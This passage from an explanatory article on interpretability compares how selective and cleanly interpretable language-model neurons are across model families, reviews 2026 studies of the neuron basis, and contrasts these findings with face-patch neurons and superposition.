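| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
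|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, still far above Goodfire's 7.8 percent. Part of the difference arises because Goodfire's test left untouched a group of neurons that is active for every token. Including them raises the share to about 18 percent. The router's sorting of tokens can also make neurons look more selective, and inneratom-ai found that it accounted for much of their apparent selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models. These results do not refute Cammarata's estimate, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear function. But they do make "clean" a poor description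 of how easily a person could follow the computation.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to produce "John".

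Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is stronger evidence than a list of the texts that activate a neuron. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so a neuron whose vector served two unrelated concepts would tend to promote both whenever it fired. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. An individual fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

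The result is compatible with a weaker kind of superposition, in which a neuron makes one clear contribution and many slight ones that matter only when added up across neurons. Practical tests also give mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

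In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues that how clean a neuron looks also depends on the texts researchers show it. Interpretability is meant partly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron with one job in ordinary text might have a different one in such situations. Similarly, in the face patches, an axis measured with unfamiliar faces did not predict how the same cell responded to familiar ones.

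### How far the face patches generalise

A population of neurons can develop a nearly linear code with few dimensions for stimuli like faces, which all have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement and differ mostly along a few dozen continuous features. Face cells are a biological precedent for this kind of code, which is a narrower claim than that they are a precedent for clean units in artificial networks.

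Superposition is also least useful under these conditions. A face always has a width and a distance between the eyes, so these features are never absent, and the interference in the three-feature example would be constant. A face patch also has far more neurons than there are dimensions to encode. A language model, by contrast, has to represent an enormous number of topics, most of which are absent from any given sentence. Orderly coding in face patches therefore isn't evidence against superposition in language models.

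Even without superposition, the face patches are weak evidence for aligned units, because only about a tenth of the AM neurons matched a single β-VAE unit well. A face cell's axis for objects does not carry over even to faces, so it is a poor guide to the units of a different system.

The 2026 studies of language models also use a different standard. By Cammarata's criterion, a typical face cell has one main job, responding to faces, whatever mixture of features its axis follows. The two kinds of code also differ in which parts of a unit's range carry information. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, most of a neuron's influence came from activations in roughly the top or bottom 3 percent of its range, whereas a face cell's response distinguishes faces across its whole range.

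The method used on face cells could show whether language models have a similar code within a single topic. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An experimenter could write texts about ships that vary separately in period, type of vessel and outcome of the voyage. They could use some of the texts to fit the neuron's axis and the rest to test whether its tuning is flat at right angles to that axis. By the present criterion, the neuron would count as clean whether it followed one of these features or a mixture of all three.
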